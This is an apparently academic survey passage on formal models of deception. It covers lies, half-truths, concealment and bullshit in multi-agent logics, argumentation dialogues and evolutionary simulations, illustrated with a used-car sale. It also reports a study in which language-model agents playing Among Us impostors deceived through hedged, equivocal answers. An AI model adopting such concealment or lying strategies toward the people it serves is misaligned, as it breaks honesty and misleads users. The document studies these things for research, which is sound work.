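Unlike a definition, the 2019 agent can use a goal and a model of b to search the available answers for one that would produce the intended belief. It can also decide that lying is too risky. Sarkadi and colleagues mention a program by Hunter and others that searches for a public announcement that will lead several agents to chosen beliefs, but that program can't represent beliefs about beliefs.

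The search covers very little, though, because the programmer wrote in the seller's desire, the two possible answers, the customer's beliefs and the rule linking safety to buying. Sarkadi and colleagues don't provide a way to calculate trust, skill or confidence, and they assume the numbers in their examples.

Some of the results also follow directly from the formula for the estimate. Skill and confidence are at most 1, so the seller's estimate never exceeds b's actual trust. A cautious seller therefore lies only when b's trust is at least 0.75, and then even a sceptic believes her. The only lies that fail are those that reckless sellers tell to sceptics whose trust is below 0.75. Skill is supposed to measure how well the seller reads b's trust, but in the formula a lack of skill always makes her underestimate it. Real people who judge others badly often overestimate how much they are trusted,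 and a con artist who makes this mistake gets caught.

The buyer makes no mistakes in reasoning either, since he draws the correct conclusion from the false premise once he accepts it. In 2010 Clark designed a "lying machine" that instead exploits common fallacies, and tested it on human subjects. Sarkadi and colleagues analysed their agents but did not test them on people.

### When deception spreads

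*The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated public goods game to study what happens to a society in which some agents deceive. The public good represents shared knowledge. In each game, a player may pay 1 unit into a pool. The pool triples in value and all the players share it equally, including those who paid nothing. In a group of five, a player gets back only 0.6 of her own unit, so she earns more by not paying.

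The population has 100 agents, all of whom start as defectors, meaning that they openly refuse to pay. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, and occasionally switch at random. These are the other strategies:

- Cooperators pay into the pool, and also pay a tax that supports the enforcers.
- Loners stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 0.3.
- Peer-punishers pay into the pool and then pay to punish each defector. Pool-punishers pay a fixed cost for punishment in advance.
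- Deceivers don't pay into the pool, but they pass as cooperators, so the punishers ignore them.
- Interrogators pay into the pool, and pay to question others and to punish the deceivers they find.

Each simulation ran for 100,000 games, and Sarkadi and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 simulations. The table shows the average percentage of agents with each strategy in the first three of their six set-ups:

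| Strategy | No deceivers | With deceivers | With deceivers and interrogators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers | – | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| Defectors | 0.1 | 32.4 | 37.8 |
| Loners | 0.1 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| Cooperators | 0.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Peer-punishers | 99.8 | 13.3 | – |
| Pool-punishers | 0.0 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Interrogators | – | – | 2.9 |

These figures are for agents who copy successful strategies slightly imperfectly. The figures were almost the same for agents who always copy the better strategy.

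Without deceivers, nearly everyone became a peer-punisher, and so nearly everyone contributed. Once deception was available, only about 19% contributed, and that share stayed the same when interrogators were added. There were then fewer deceivers but more defectors. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the interrogators, because the set-up that added them also removed the peer-punishers. At the average numbers in the table, punishment reduced a defector's payoff by about 0.45 per game before the set-up changed and 0.21 after.

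The cost of deceiving helps to explain why the interrogators achieved so little. It has two parts:

cost = n × (1 − t) × (1 − s) + i × (1 − s) × 0.8

Here n is the number of agents the deceiver has to convince, s is her communicative skill (0.5 in these simulations), i is the number of interrogators, and t is trust, defined as the proportion of the population who are not open defectors. The model multiplies the total by 4/99 because agents play in small groups. With the average numbers from the last column, deceiving costs about 0.35 per game, compared with 1 for contributing, and interrogators account for only 0.05 of that 0.35. Without defectors or loners, deceivers would earn less than ordinary cooperators only if more than 60 of the 100 agents were interrogators.

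Trust lowers the cost of deception in this formula. Where nobody openly defects, t is 1 and the first part of the cost disappears. The society of peer-punishers was therefore almost defenceless against the first deceiver, who could keep her contribution at practically no cost. The cost formula and the assumption that punishers can't recognise deceivers imply fairly directly that deceivers can invade such a society. The simulation adds an estimate of how far cooperation falls when agents copy one another, which is hard to work out from the formulas alone.

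In their later set-ups, Sarkadi and colleagues had interrogators punish defectors as well. They conclude that institutions can restore cooperation if they investigate and regulate both defection and deception in a decentralised way, case by case.

An earlier simulation, in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. Even a very small number of deceivers, present only briefly, could shift the population towards exploitation. Whether deceivers could establish themselves depended strongly on how much deceiving reduced their payoffs. In *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, Sarkadi and Lewis (2024) modelled how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in agent societies.

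The agents in the 2021 simulation don't hold beliefs or send messages with any content. The simulation defines a deceiver by a payoff formula, so it can't distinguish a lie from a half-truth. The BMW seller does have a model of her customer's mind, but she isn't part of a simulated society.

### Players without written plans

Agents that run on language models don't need a programmer to write out their possible statements. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2, a language model from 2024, play 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks, and a few are impostors, who kill crewmates and try to avoid detection. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject.

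These agents have no BDI architecture, although they receive some of the same components. Each gets its secret role and goals, a description of what it can see, and a list of possible actions. Before acting, it writes a short summary of recent events and some reasoning. During a meeting, its only action is to speak. The experimenters gave it no hand-written rules for deceiving.

Milkowski and Weninger classified the statements using speech act theory and interpersonal deception theory, which was also the source of the 2019 model's notions of trust and skill. Nearly all of the statements were directives, such as a suggestion that everyone check a particular room. Impostors made slightly more denials and explanations than crewmates did. When players deceived, they mostly gave vague or hedged answers that they could later explain away, and rarely said anything outright false. They deceived more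 under social pressure, but deception had no reliable connection with winning. Impostors won more often than crewmates, which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to the structure of the game, since impostors only have to hide while the crew must finish its tasks or agree on whom to eject. Llama 3.2 is well behind current models, so stronger ones may play quite differently.

The 2019 seller agent could not have equivocated, because its programmer gave it only two answers, "safe" and "unsafe", and its model of the customer did not include what he would conclude from "I've never had any complaints about it".

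## Lying and concealment in formal argument

The customer in the 2019 program can believe or disbelieve the dealer, but he can't object or ask how she knows. Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, models conversations in which people give reasons and attack each other's reasons. Sarkadi (2020), in *Argumentation-based Dialogue Games for Modelling Deception*, recommends it for studying deceptive machines, partly because it can represent agents whose conclusions about each other's minds are open to correction.

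### Arguments and attacks

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments and recording only which ones attack which. An abstract argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with these attacks. Three arguments about the car will do to begin with:

- α: "The car is sound, because it drives well and the paint is unmarked."
- β: "It has been in an accident, because a garage has a record of the repair."
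- γ: "That record belongs to another car."

β attacks α, and γ attacks β.

The grounded extension is the set of arguments that a cautious evaluation accepts. The evaluation first accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Formally, a set S defends an argument if members of S attack every attacker of that argument. F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest conflict-free set for which F(S) = S. For the car, F(∅) = {γ}, F({γ}) = {α, γ}, and applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {α, γ}.

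| Arguments put forward | Grounded extension |
|---|---|
| α | α |
| α, β | β |
| α, β, γ | α, γ |
| α, β, γ, where β also attacks γ | None |

The last row shows how cautious the grounded extension is. If β and γ attack each other, {β} and {α, γ} are both coherent positions, and the grounded extension includes neither. Acceptance here quite literally means surviving challenge. Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* describes a game between a proponent and an opponent in which the proponent can win for an argument exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension.

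### Inventing an argument or hiding one

Suppose b produces the repair record. The seller knows it is genuine but invents γ, and α stands. Suppose instead that she has the only copy and leaves it in a drawer. Then α is the only argument anyone puts forward, and it stands again.

Either way, b concludes that the car is sound. But he can attack γ by comparing registration numbers, whereas he would find the hidden record only if he thought to ask about it.

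One can't detect either kind of dishonesty from the attacks alone. A seller who believes the garage mixed up two cars would produce the same framework as one who made γ up. To find the lie, one has to compare what a puts forward with the arguments she really has, much as LIE compares what she communicates with what she believes.

### When it pays to reveal everything

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé (2009), in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, ask when agents have no reason to lie or hide arguments. In their model, each agent i has a set of arguments A_i and cares only about getting one focal argument f_i accepted. The agents all put forward their arguments at once, and a judge accepts the grounded extension of the combined set. The procedure is strategy-proof if no agent can do better than by revealing exactly the arguments she has, whatever the others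 do.

They begin with agents who can hide arguments but not invent them. Write GE(X) for the grounded extension of the arguments in X, and A_−i for whatever the other agents reveal. The procedure is strategy-proof if and only if, for every agent i, every part S of A_i and every A_−i,

f_i ∉ GE(A_i ∪ A_−i) implies f_i ∉ GE((A_i ∖ S) ∪ A_−i).

Under this condition, an agent who loses when she reveals all her arguments also loses when she hides some of them. The seller with the record in her drawer violates the condition. Her set of arguments is {α, β}, and her focal argument is α. If she reveals both, α is defeated, but if she hides β, α is accepted.

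A less obvious failure needs a longer chain of attacks. Rahwan and colleagues give one with four unnamed arguments, which the car trade can supply with content:

| Who has it | Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a | "The car is sound" | Nothing |
| c, a rival seller | "The corner garage repaired it after a crash" | "The car is sound" |
| The garage | "We have no record of that repair" | c's argument |
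| a | "That garage lost its records in a flood" | The garage's argument |

Suppose each party wants its own argument accepted, and a wants "the car is sound" accepted. If a reveals everything she knows, the flood defeats the garage's argument, c's argument is accepted and a loses. If she hides the flood, the garage's argument is accepted, c's is defeated and she wins. Hiding the flood therefore helps her, though she might not realise this until the others have spoken.

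The exact condition is nearly a restatement of what strategy-proofness means for agents who only want one argument accepted, and Rahwan and colleagues admit that it is hard to apply, so they also give a condition on the attacks. One argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from it to the other. No agent gains by hiding arguments if no agent has an argument that attacks her own focal argument, directly or indirectly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if agent a also has an engineer's report that the bodywork is original, which attacks c's argument, then "the car is sound" is accepted whether or not she mentions the flood.

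When agents can also invent arguments, the exact condition stays the same except that the agent may replace A_i with any set of arguments at all:

f_i ∉ GE(A_i ∪ A_−i) implies f_i ∉ GE(S ∪ A_−i), for every set S.

The corresponding condition on attacks is much more demanding. It requires that no argument an agent lacks defends her focal argument, even indirectly. In the car sale, γ violates this condition. Nearly every objection has some conceivable reply, so the condition will seldom hold where people can say what they like. The result for hiding assumes a verifier who can check whether an agent has an argument, as a court does when it discards a defendant's claim that aliens abducted him at the time of the crime. Checking documents probably protects a car buyer better than carefully evaluating what the seller says.

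Honesty and lying also mean something slightly different here. An honest agent has to reveal every argument she has, including those against her, so a seller who simply doesn't volunteer the repair record isn't honest. An agent lies if she puts forward an argument that isn't in her set. This definition covers both a seller who knows that γ is false and one who has no idea whether it is, so it counts bluffs as lies.

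### Lies, bullshit and deception

Caminada (2009), in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, keeps the categories apart. His example concerns a bank:

- A: "Hortis Bank is close to bankruptcy, because of its mortgage-backed securities."
- B: "The state will save it, because the finance minister promised to."
- C: "Not even the state has enough money to save it."

Argument C attacks argument B, which attacks argument A. Bob has all three arguments and therefore accepts A and C. Alex has only A and also accepts it. If Bob tells Alex that A is wrong, he lies, because his own arguments support A. If he tells Alex only B, the argument about the minister's promise, Alex will reject A. Bob can deceive Alex with this true statement because new information can overturn Alex's conclusion. Caminada points out that in ordinary logic, leaving information out can make the hearer miss conclusions but can't lead him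 to wrong ones.

The seller can do the same if the garage has mistyped one digit of the registration number. She truthfully tells b that the number on the record isn't this car's, and leaves out that the garage has admitted the mistake. The definition of a half-truth had trouble with such cases because it used an ordinary conditional, so two half-truths with the same false conclusion always combined into a third, even if the two remarks together would have made b suspicious. With arguments, "it passed its inspection" and "it has a brand-new front end" can each support α, while an argument built from both attacks α.

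Bullshit becomes a matter of degree: the fewer of the relevant arguments a speaker bases her claim on, the more it is bullshit. Alex and Bob both say that the bank is close to bankruptcy, but Alex's claim is more bullshit than Bob's because Alex couldn't defend it against someone who mentions the minister. This improves on BIC, which did not distinguish the careful seller from one who had checked nothing.

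The formal version needs repair. When two people agree about an argument, Caminada counts X as at least as knowledgeable as Y if X can maintain the position against every critic against whom Y can maintain it. He adds that anyone who has all of Y's arguments and more will qualify. But suppose a critic attacks C by arguing that the state can borrow the money. Bob has to give up C, so the minister's promise stands and he has to give up A as well. Alex has never heard of the promise, so he can keep A because nothing he knows attacks it. By the definition, Bob isn't at least as knowledgeable as Alex about A, although he is supposed to be the better informed of the two.

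Customers who test a seller with questions they can already answer may still be fooled. Caminada notes that a bullshitter's easiest defence is to find out which arguments customers are likely to know and learn those.

### Debating dishonestly

In the work described so far, one person makes a claim or everyone speaks at once. *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama 2012) instead has two players take turns and allows them to use false or inaccurate arguments to win. In a later version, *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama 2013), each player has a set of rules and adds to it the rules that the opponent reveals. A player must answer each claim with an argument that defeats it, or lose.

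His example is a trial:

1. The prosecutor argues that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive.
2. The defence replies that there is no evidence.
3. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness.
4. The defence replies that it was too dark for the witness to be credible.

A prosecutor who argues honestly has no answer to the objection that it was dark, and she loses. She could instead lie by replying that the witness saw the suspect under the light of the victim's apartment, even though she knows the light was broken.

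Sakama grades claims by how far they depart from the player's beliefs. Suppose a car seller argues, "This car has never been in an accident, because no garage has a record of one."

| Grade | The seller's beliefs |
|---|---|
| Credible | She knows of no record and concludes that the car is sound |
| Misleading | She thinks the car is sound, but for a different reason, and knows that there is a record |
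| Incredible | Her information allows two coherent views, and the car is sound in only one of them |
| Incorrect | She has no reason to think that the car is sound, but doesn't believe that it has crashed |
| False | She believes that it has crashed |

In BIC, false claims are lies, and incredible and incorrect claims are two kinds of bullshit. Misleading claims have no category because BIC covers only the statement, not the reason given for it. Sakama recommends that a player use a credible claim if possible, then an incredible one, then an incorrect one, and a false one only as a last resort. He considers misleading claims useless for winning, since the player could make a credible claim with the same conclusion. That seems too quick, because the buyer may be able to rebut the player's real reason but not the false one.

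The prosecutor's last claim is graded incorrect rather than false, because none of her own rules implies that it was dark. Her argument also assumes that the light was working, which she knows is untrue, but this does not affect the grade because grades depend on an argument's conclusions.

Sakama proves that an honest player wins if her information strictly includes her opponent's, and infers that a better-informed player has no reason to be dishonest. This holds for a player who only wants to win some debate. But the car seller needs to win the debate about whether this car is sound, and if she believes it has crashed, she can't open with a credible claim. She therefore has good reason to lie even though she knows more than b.

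To find a lie that works, the seller could use the method in *Abduction in Argumentation Frameworks and its Use in Debate Games*, a follow-up to Sakama's debate games, which lets a player start from an argument she can't justify and search for conditions that would justify it. Starting from α, she would arrive at γ. In *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019), an agent compares the arguments that stand among a speaker's public announcements with those that stand in his model of her private arguments. If the seller's announcements support α, and the buyer thinks that she has seen the repair record and has no answer to it, he should be suspicious. But the comparison does not easily distinguish faking from honest indecision.

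### Keeping a lie going

*When Is It Okay to Lie?* (Sklar, Parsons and Davies, 2005) starts from a dialogue system in which agents cannot lie. Each agent has private beliefs and a public record of what she has said, called her commitment store. She may assert p only if she has an acceptable argument for p, drawn from her own beliefs and the other agent's public commitments. The other agent may challenge the assertion, and the speaker must then give her reasons.

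A liar who had to answer challenges from her own beliefs would give herself away. Sklar and colleagues therefore give her a set J of false justifications, which she doesn't believe but keeps ready to use. She may assert p as a lie when

- her beliefs and the hearer's commitments support an acceptable argument for ¬p, and
- the same beliefs and commitments, with J added, support an acceptable argument for p.

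The framework has no special move for lying, because marking a message as a lie would expose it. A lie is barefaced when J contains only the lie. A lie is direct if the agent disbelieves what she asserts, and indirect if she disbelieves one of the reasons she relies on, as Sakama's prosecutor does.

Suppose b challenges the seller as far as he can:

| Speaker | Statement | Arguments that now stand |
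|---|---|---|
| a | α: "The car is sound" | α |
| b | β: "A garage repaired it after an accident" | β |
| a | γ: "That record belongs to another car" | α, γ |
| b | δ: "It has this car's registration number on it" | β, δ |
| a | ε: "The garage mistyped the number" | α, γ, ε |

The lie about the car has led to two more, and b can check the last one by phoning the garage. Sklar and colleagues call this a "cascade of false commitments". The logics of belief don't represent any of this. Once a has said α, she satisfies LIE, whatever she has to say next, and hearers in the logic of announcements never ask her for a reason.

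Further lies can contradict one another. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, discuss a murder suspect whose identity card was found near the scene. He says that someone had stolen it. Later, as an alibi, he says that he was at facility A, but nobody can enter facility A without an identity card. Neither statement is suspicious alone, and the prosecutor could not have attacked the theft story until the suspect gave his alibi. A true statement can also give the opponent something to use. If the seller truthfully mentions that she has always used the corner garage, b learns whom to phone. Governatori and colleagues show that choosing what to disclose in such games can be computationally hard, so even a seller who can foresee every reply may not be able to work out her best move in time.

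Concealment takes much less work than lying. A seller who hides the repair record has nothing to defend and needs no set J, at least until b asks whether a record exists. This supports one of the reasons Sakama and colleagues gave for preferring withholding to lying.

A liar also has to remember what she told each person. Sklar and colleagues give her a separate J for each hearer, and a lie stays in that hearer's J from when she tells it until she retracts it. If she tells b that the record belongs to another car and tells his brother that the garage repaired only a scratch, each story may hold up on its own, but the brothers might compare them.

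How much effort lying takes depends on the hearer. If b never objects, one lie is enough. A liar can also choose any premises that suit her, while an honest speaker is limited to what she believes. Sklar and colleagues suggest that inventing an argument may therefore be easier than finding an honest one, at least in the short term.

Their rule is also too strict on her, because J has to support p against everything she privately believes, including objections that b could never raise. If she was the only one who saw the crash, she may lie about it only if she has a justification that outweighs her own memory. A real liar only needs to outargue the person she is talking to, and for that she needs a model of his mind, as the dealer with the BMW had.

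### Lies that help the whole group

People may share all their arguments and still disagree about which to accept, because a framework can allow several coherent positions. *Manipulation in Group Argument Evaluation* (Caminada, Pigozzi and Podlaszewski, 2011) studies how a group can combine its members' positions. Each member accepts, rejects or remains undecided about every argument. Under the sceptical method, the group first accepts or rejects an argument only if all the members do. It then changes any verdict that has lost its support to "undecided". For example, a rejection becomes "undecided" if the group accepts none of the argument's attackers.

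Suppose b and his brother are buying the car together. They agree that it has been in exactly one accident. A garage bill suggests a rear collision, and a photograph suggests a side collision. The two arguments attack each other, and both attack "the car is sound".

| Argument | b's view | His brother's view | Group, both honest | Group, if b pretends to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | Accept | Reject | Undecided | Reject |
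| Hit from the side | Reject | Accept | Undecided | Accept |
| Sound | Reject | Reject | Undecided | Reject |

When both brothers are honest, the group can't reject "sound", although both brothers do, because the group has accepted no argument against it. If b pretends to share his brother's view, the group's position differs from b's real view on two arguments instead of three. Caminada and colleagues count such disagreements, and by that measure b is better off. So is his brother, who now agrees with the group completely.

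Caminada and colleagues prove that, under the sceptical method, any lie that benefits the liar also benefits the other members. They call such lies benevolent. The group adopts only verdicts that every member submitted, so the others agree with every verdict that the lie adds, while the liar may disagree with some of them. If she gains on balance, the others gain at least as much.

The credulous method gives no such guarantee. It accepts an argument if at least one member accepts it and nobody rejects it. Suppose b accepts γ, the argument that the repair record belongs to another car, and his brother is undecided about it. The group then accepts γ. If the brother instead pretends to be certain that the record is genuine, the two views conflict and the group is undecided, so his lie has moved the group from b's position to his own real one.

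Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2017), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy-Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation*, tried other measures of disagreement, including some that treat "undecided" as halfway between accepting and rejecting. Lies under the sceptical method remained benevolent with all of these measures. However, these models assume that members want the group's position to resemble their own, which would not be true of a third brother who owned the car and cared only about selling it. Benevolence also does not depend on whether the group's position is correct.

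Even a benevolent lie has a drawback that the count of disagreements doesn't measure. The sceptical method normally ensures that nobody has to defend in public a claim that he privately rejects, but after his lie, b has to join his brother in telling the seller that something hit the car from the side, which b doesn't believe.

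## The assumption that agents believe everything their beliefs imply

The murder suspect told conflicting stories about his identity card because he hadn't worked out what his own claims implied, which is an ordinary mistake. Agents in BIC and in the logic of announcements never make it, because they believe every logical truth and every consequence of their beliefs, however long a person would need to find it. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

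### Where omniscience comes from

Omniscience follows from the rule for B_b alone. Suppose that b believes φ and χ, and that ψ follows from them logically.

1. Since b believes φ and χ, both are true in every world that his arrows reach.
2. Since ψ follows from them, no world makes φ and χ true and ψ false.
3. So ψ is true in every world that his arrows reach, which means that he believes ψ.

A logical truth follows without any premises, so every agent believes it. The argument uses no condition on the arrows, so giving up D, 4 or 5 would not avoid this result.

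Hintikka recognized this difficulty in *Knowledge and Belief* and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, first responded by changing the terminology. He thought that someone who knows the axioms of a theory but can't state its distant consequences shouldn't be called inconsistent, because the word suggests irrationality or dishonesty. He called the denial of such a consequence "indefensible" instead. Critics objected that this word blames the proposition when the fault lies in the person's limited abilities. The new terminology also doesn't give a theory of lying a way to separate dishonesty from a failure to see a consequence.

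### Honest mistakes that count as lies

The rules and printed clues of a sudoku together imply the number in every square. Suppose they imply that the corner contains a 7. Agent a believes the rules and the clues, but she makes a mistake and concludes that the corner contains a 4.

If she tells b that the corner is a 4, hoping to help him, BIC classifies her as lying. Her beliefs imply that the corner is a 7, so in BIC she believes that it isn't a 4, but she tells b that it is and intends him to believe it. If she wants to mislead him and tells him that it is a 7, BIC classifies her as sincere. Both verdicts are wrong. BIC does classify Pablo correctly when he accidentally tells the truth in *The Wall*, but only because his beliefs don't imply that Ramon is in the cemetery.

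BIC also rules out dishonesty about pure logic. The sentence "if the rules and clues hold, the corner contains a 7" is a tautology. To lie by asserting it, agent a would have to believe a contradiction, and to bullshit she would have to lack any belief about it. Sakama and colleagues prove that neither is possible and call such acts "meaningless". She can't withhold the tautology either, because a rule of BIC makes everyone always communicate every logical truth to everyone else. Nor can she communicate "the rules and clues hold, and the corner contains a 4", because it is a contradiction, which nobody in BIC can communicate. So if a liar tells a long story containing a contradiction she hasn't noticed, BIC doesn't count her as communicating that story.

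Principle K also affects communication. A seller who says the car has never been in an accident also communicates "it has never been in an accident or it once belonged to the Pope". She believes both halves are false, so this is a second lie. If the second half is "or it will rain tomorrow", and she has no opinion about the weather, she is bullshitting. If it is "or it is for sale", which she believes, she is sincere. With one remark, she therefore lies, bullshits and speaks sincerely. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom may seem too strong, but they don't pursue the matter.

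### Two facts that the buyer doesn't connect

Let g be "the corner garage has repaired this car". The seller hands b a thick folder. The service book in it shows that g is true, and a leaflet many pages later states that the corner garage repairs only cars damaged in accidents, so g → ¬p. He reads and believes both but never infers ¬p from them. When she tells him that the car has never been in an accident (p), he believes her.

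In KD45, b believes ¬p as soon as he has read both pages, so he is in the same position as the buyer who found the garage bill. He can't believe the seller without giving up his belief in something he read.

BIC also gives the wrong account of the seller, who was counting on b not to connect the two facts. By handing him the folder she communicates g and g → ¬p, so by principle K she also communicates ¬p, that the car has crashed. She therefore isn't withholding ¬p or telling a half-truth, since both definitions require her not to communicate it. BIC counts her as sincere until she says that the car is sound. Anyone who hides an unwelcome condition in the small print also relies on readers not to work out what the text implies, and BIC can't represent this common form of deception.

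### Explicit and implicit belief

In 1984 Hector Levesque distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which follow from them. Exp_b φ means that b explicitly believes φ, and Imp_b φ means that b implicitly believes it. The buyer believes implicitly, but not explicitly, that the car has crashed. An adequate logic should let him both overlook the accident and explicitly believe the seller, because he has been deceived only if he does both.

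Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations, which can leave a sentence neither true nor false, or make it both. Reading g → ¬p as "not g or not p", two situations are enough for the buyer:

| Situation | g | p |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | True and false | True |
| s2 | True | True and false |

The formulas g, p and "not g or not p" are all true in both situations, so he explicitly believes all three. But "not p" is true only in s2, so he doesn't explicitly believe it.

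However, "either g and not g, or p and not p" is also true in both situations. The buyer therefore explicitly believes that one of two contradictions is true, which seems wrong when he has only failed to connect two pages. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, points out that explicit beliefs in Levesque's logic are closed under conjunction, so the buyer can't believe the two facts separately without also believing their conjunction. Levesque's original logic also covered only one agent and had no beliefs about beliefs, which a theory of lying needs. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added both in 1987.

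### Awareness and frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic of awareness, which keeps the arrows for implicit belief and gives each agent a list of sentences he is aware of. An agent explicitly believes a sentence when he implicitly believes it and it is on his list. If ¬p isn't on b's list, b can explicitly believe g and g → ¬p without explicitly believing that the car has crashed.

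However, he can't believe the seller. To believe p explicitly, he would have to believe it implicitly, and he already implicitly believes ¬p. If implicit beliefs have to be consistent, this logic can describe a buyer who doesn't know about the accident, but not one who is convinced that it never happened. If they may be inconsistent, he implicitly believes everything, so he explicitly believes every sentence he is aware of, including the one about the Pope.

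It is also unclear what awareness is. If it means having the relevant concepts, anyone who understands g → ¬p is aware of ¬p, so the buyer realises there was an accident. Fagin and Halpern mention another reading, on which an agent is aware of a sentence if he can work out whether it is true within some limit of time or memory. This would explain why ¬p is missing from the list, but the logic doesn't model this reasoning, so the modeller still has to write the list. Lorini regards the ambiguity as a reason to do without awareness.

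Their logic of local reasoning handles the buyer better. It gives him several "frames of mind", each a set of worlds, and he explicitly believes whatever is true in every world of at least one frame. One frame can contain the worlds where g is true, another the worlds where g → ¬p is true, and a third, which he is in when he talks to the seller, the worlds where p is true. He then explicitly believes all three sentences, but he doesn't explicitly believe ¬p, because each frame contains a world where p is true.

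This logic still makes him logically omniscient within each frame. He believes every logical truth and everything that follows from any one of his beliefs, however long the derivation. If the folder had given both facts in a single sentence, he would have seen the accident immediately. The division into frames plausibly explains why people miss connections between things they learned separately, but the modeller again decides what the frames are.

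### Impossible worlds

Another repair keeps the rule for belief but changes the worlds. In the 1970s Hintikka allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent hasn't detected, and Veikko Rantala proposed a similar idea. The modeller can list which sentences are true at such a world without obeying the laws of logic.

Suppose that before the seller speaks, b considers two worlds possible. One is an ordinary world where g and g → ¬p are true and a knows the car has crashed. The other is an impossible world where g, g → ¬p, p and B_a p are all true but ¬p isn't. Neither p nor ¬p is true in both worlds, so b has no opinion about p. When a says p, b keeps only the arrow to the impossible world, where a believes p. He now believes her, still believes what he read in the folder, and still has an arrow left.

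The same freedom lets the modeller describe a buyer who believes "one owner and no accidents" but doesn't believe "no accidents". No principle of belief holds in every impossible world, so the modeller has to restrict which worlds are allowed. A restriction that fits the buyer's abilities would need some account of those abilities. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that two of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail. He also argues that an approach by the logician M. J. Cresswell, once amended to avoid its worst results, becomes a sentential model, in which an agent's attitudes are to sentences. Defenders of possible worlds have often criticised such models.

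### Belief bases

Lorini starts by giving each agent a belief base, a stored list of sentences. Exp_b φ holds exactly when φ is on b's list. Lorini then computes the arrows from the lists, so that b considers a state possible when everything on his list is true there. As usual, b implicitly believes whatever is true in every state he considers possible.

If b's list is {g, g → ¬p}, he believes ¬p implicitly but not explicitly. Agents also share a common ground of public information, which limits the states that any of them considers. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019) describes an agent's implicit beliefs as whatever she can deduce from the common ground and her private information. If everybody in town knew what kind of work the corner garage did, b would implicitly believe that the car had crashed even if his list contained only g.

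Lists can include sentences about other agents' lists. The seller's can contain ¬p, Exp_b g, Exp_b(g → ¬p) and ¬Exp_b ¬p. The last three mean that b has both facts but hasn't drawn the conclusion, which is what she is relying on. In BIC she couldn't believe this, because believing that b accepts both premises would commit her to believing that he accepts the conclusion.

In Lorini's main logic, b can't add p to his list, because no state makes g, g → ¬p and p all true, and the logic requires every agent to consider some state possible. If we drop that requirement, b implicitly believes everything, but his list still contains only three sentences. This is better than the logic of awareness, where his explicit beliefs would increase too.

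In Lorini's logic, an agent explicitly believes only what is on a list, not everything the list implies. A buyer whose list includes "one owner and no accidents" doesn't explicitly believe "no accidents" unless that is listed separately. The logic explains where an agent's possible worlds come from, but not why the agent draws some conclusions and misses others.

The table summarises how b fares in each logic:

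| Repair | Can he overlook the accident? | Can he also believe the seller? | What he still concludes automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levesque's situations | Yes | Yes | Conjunctions of his beliefs and some other consequences |
| Awareness | Yes | Only if implicit beliefs can be inconsistent | Any consequence that is on his awareness list |
| Frames of mind | Yes | Yes | Logical truths and whatever follows from any single belief |
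| Impossible worlds | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless the modeller restricts the worlds |
| Belief bases | Yes | Only if implicit beliefs can be inconsistent | Nothing |

Some other logics that Lorini mentions come closer to explaining an agent's limits. Kurt Konolige gave agents an incomplete set of deduction rules, and others have modelled reasoning as a process in which each inference takes time. In the second kind of logic, b could believe the seller on Monday, then combine the two facts on Tuesday and realise that she had misled him. The modeller would still have to choose which rules b uses and how fast he reasons.

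### How hard the reasoning is

Logically omniscient agents solve problems that no computer is known to solve quickly. A truth table that checks whether a sentence is a logical truth needs a row for every combination of truth values, which is about a trillion rows for a sentence built from 40 basic ones. Faster methods often work, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

The people who use these logics face a similar task when they ask whether a formula about agents could be true in some model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports results for the logic of knowledge with truthful public announcements:

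- With one agent, the problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the same problem in ordinary propositional logic.
- With several agents, it is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory, but most computer scientists expect them to take even longer to solve.

The second case is harder because agents can have beliefs about one another's beliefs to any depth, and a model has to represent all of them. Halpern and Yoram Moses had already shown that reasoning about several agents is PSPACE-hard even without announcements.

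Limiting the conclusions agents draw from their beliefs doesn't make them easier to reason about. Lorini proves that his logic is also PSPACE-complete. If a formula with n parts can be true, it is true in some model with at most 2^n worlds, so a formula with 20 parts may need up to about a million. But his belief bases, which list what each agent explicitly believes, can make particular models much more compact. To represent a buyer with no opinion on 30 independent questions, a Kripke model needs more than a billion worlds, while a belief base can be empty. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) uses the same semantics and treats an agent's belief base as her state.

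The results for announcements concern knowledge and true statements, so they don't directly settle how hard it is to reason about lies. Van Ditmarsch hoped his analysis would make it easier to find out. His logic includes the beliefs of several agents, so reasoning in it is at least as hard as reasoning about those beliefs alone. He reduces formulas about lies to formulas about present beliefs, which can make them exponentially longer.

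### Defining lies by explicit belief

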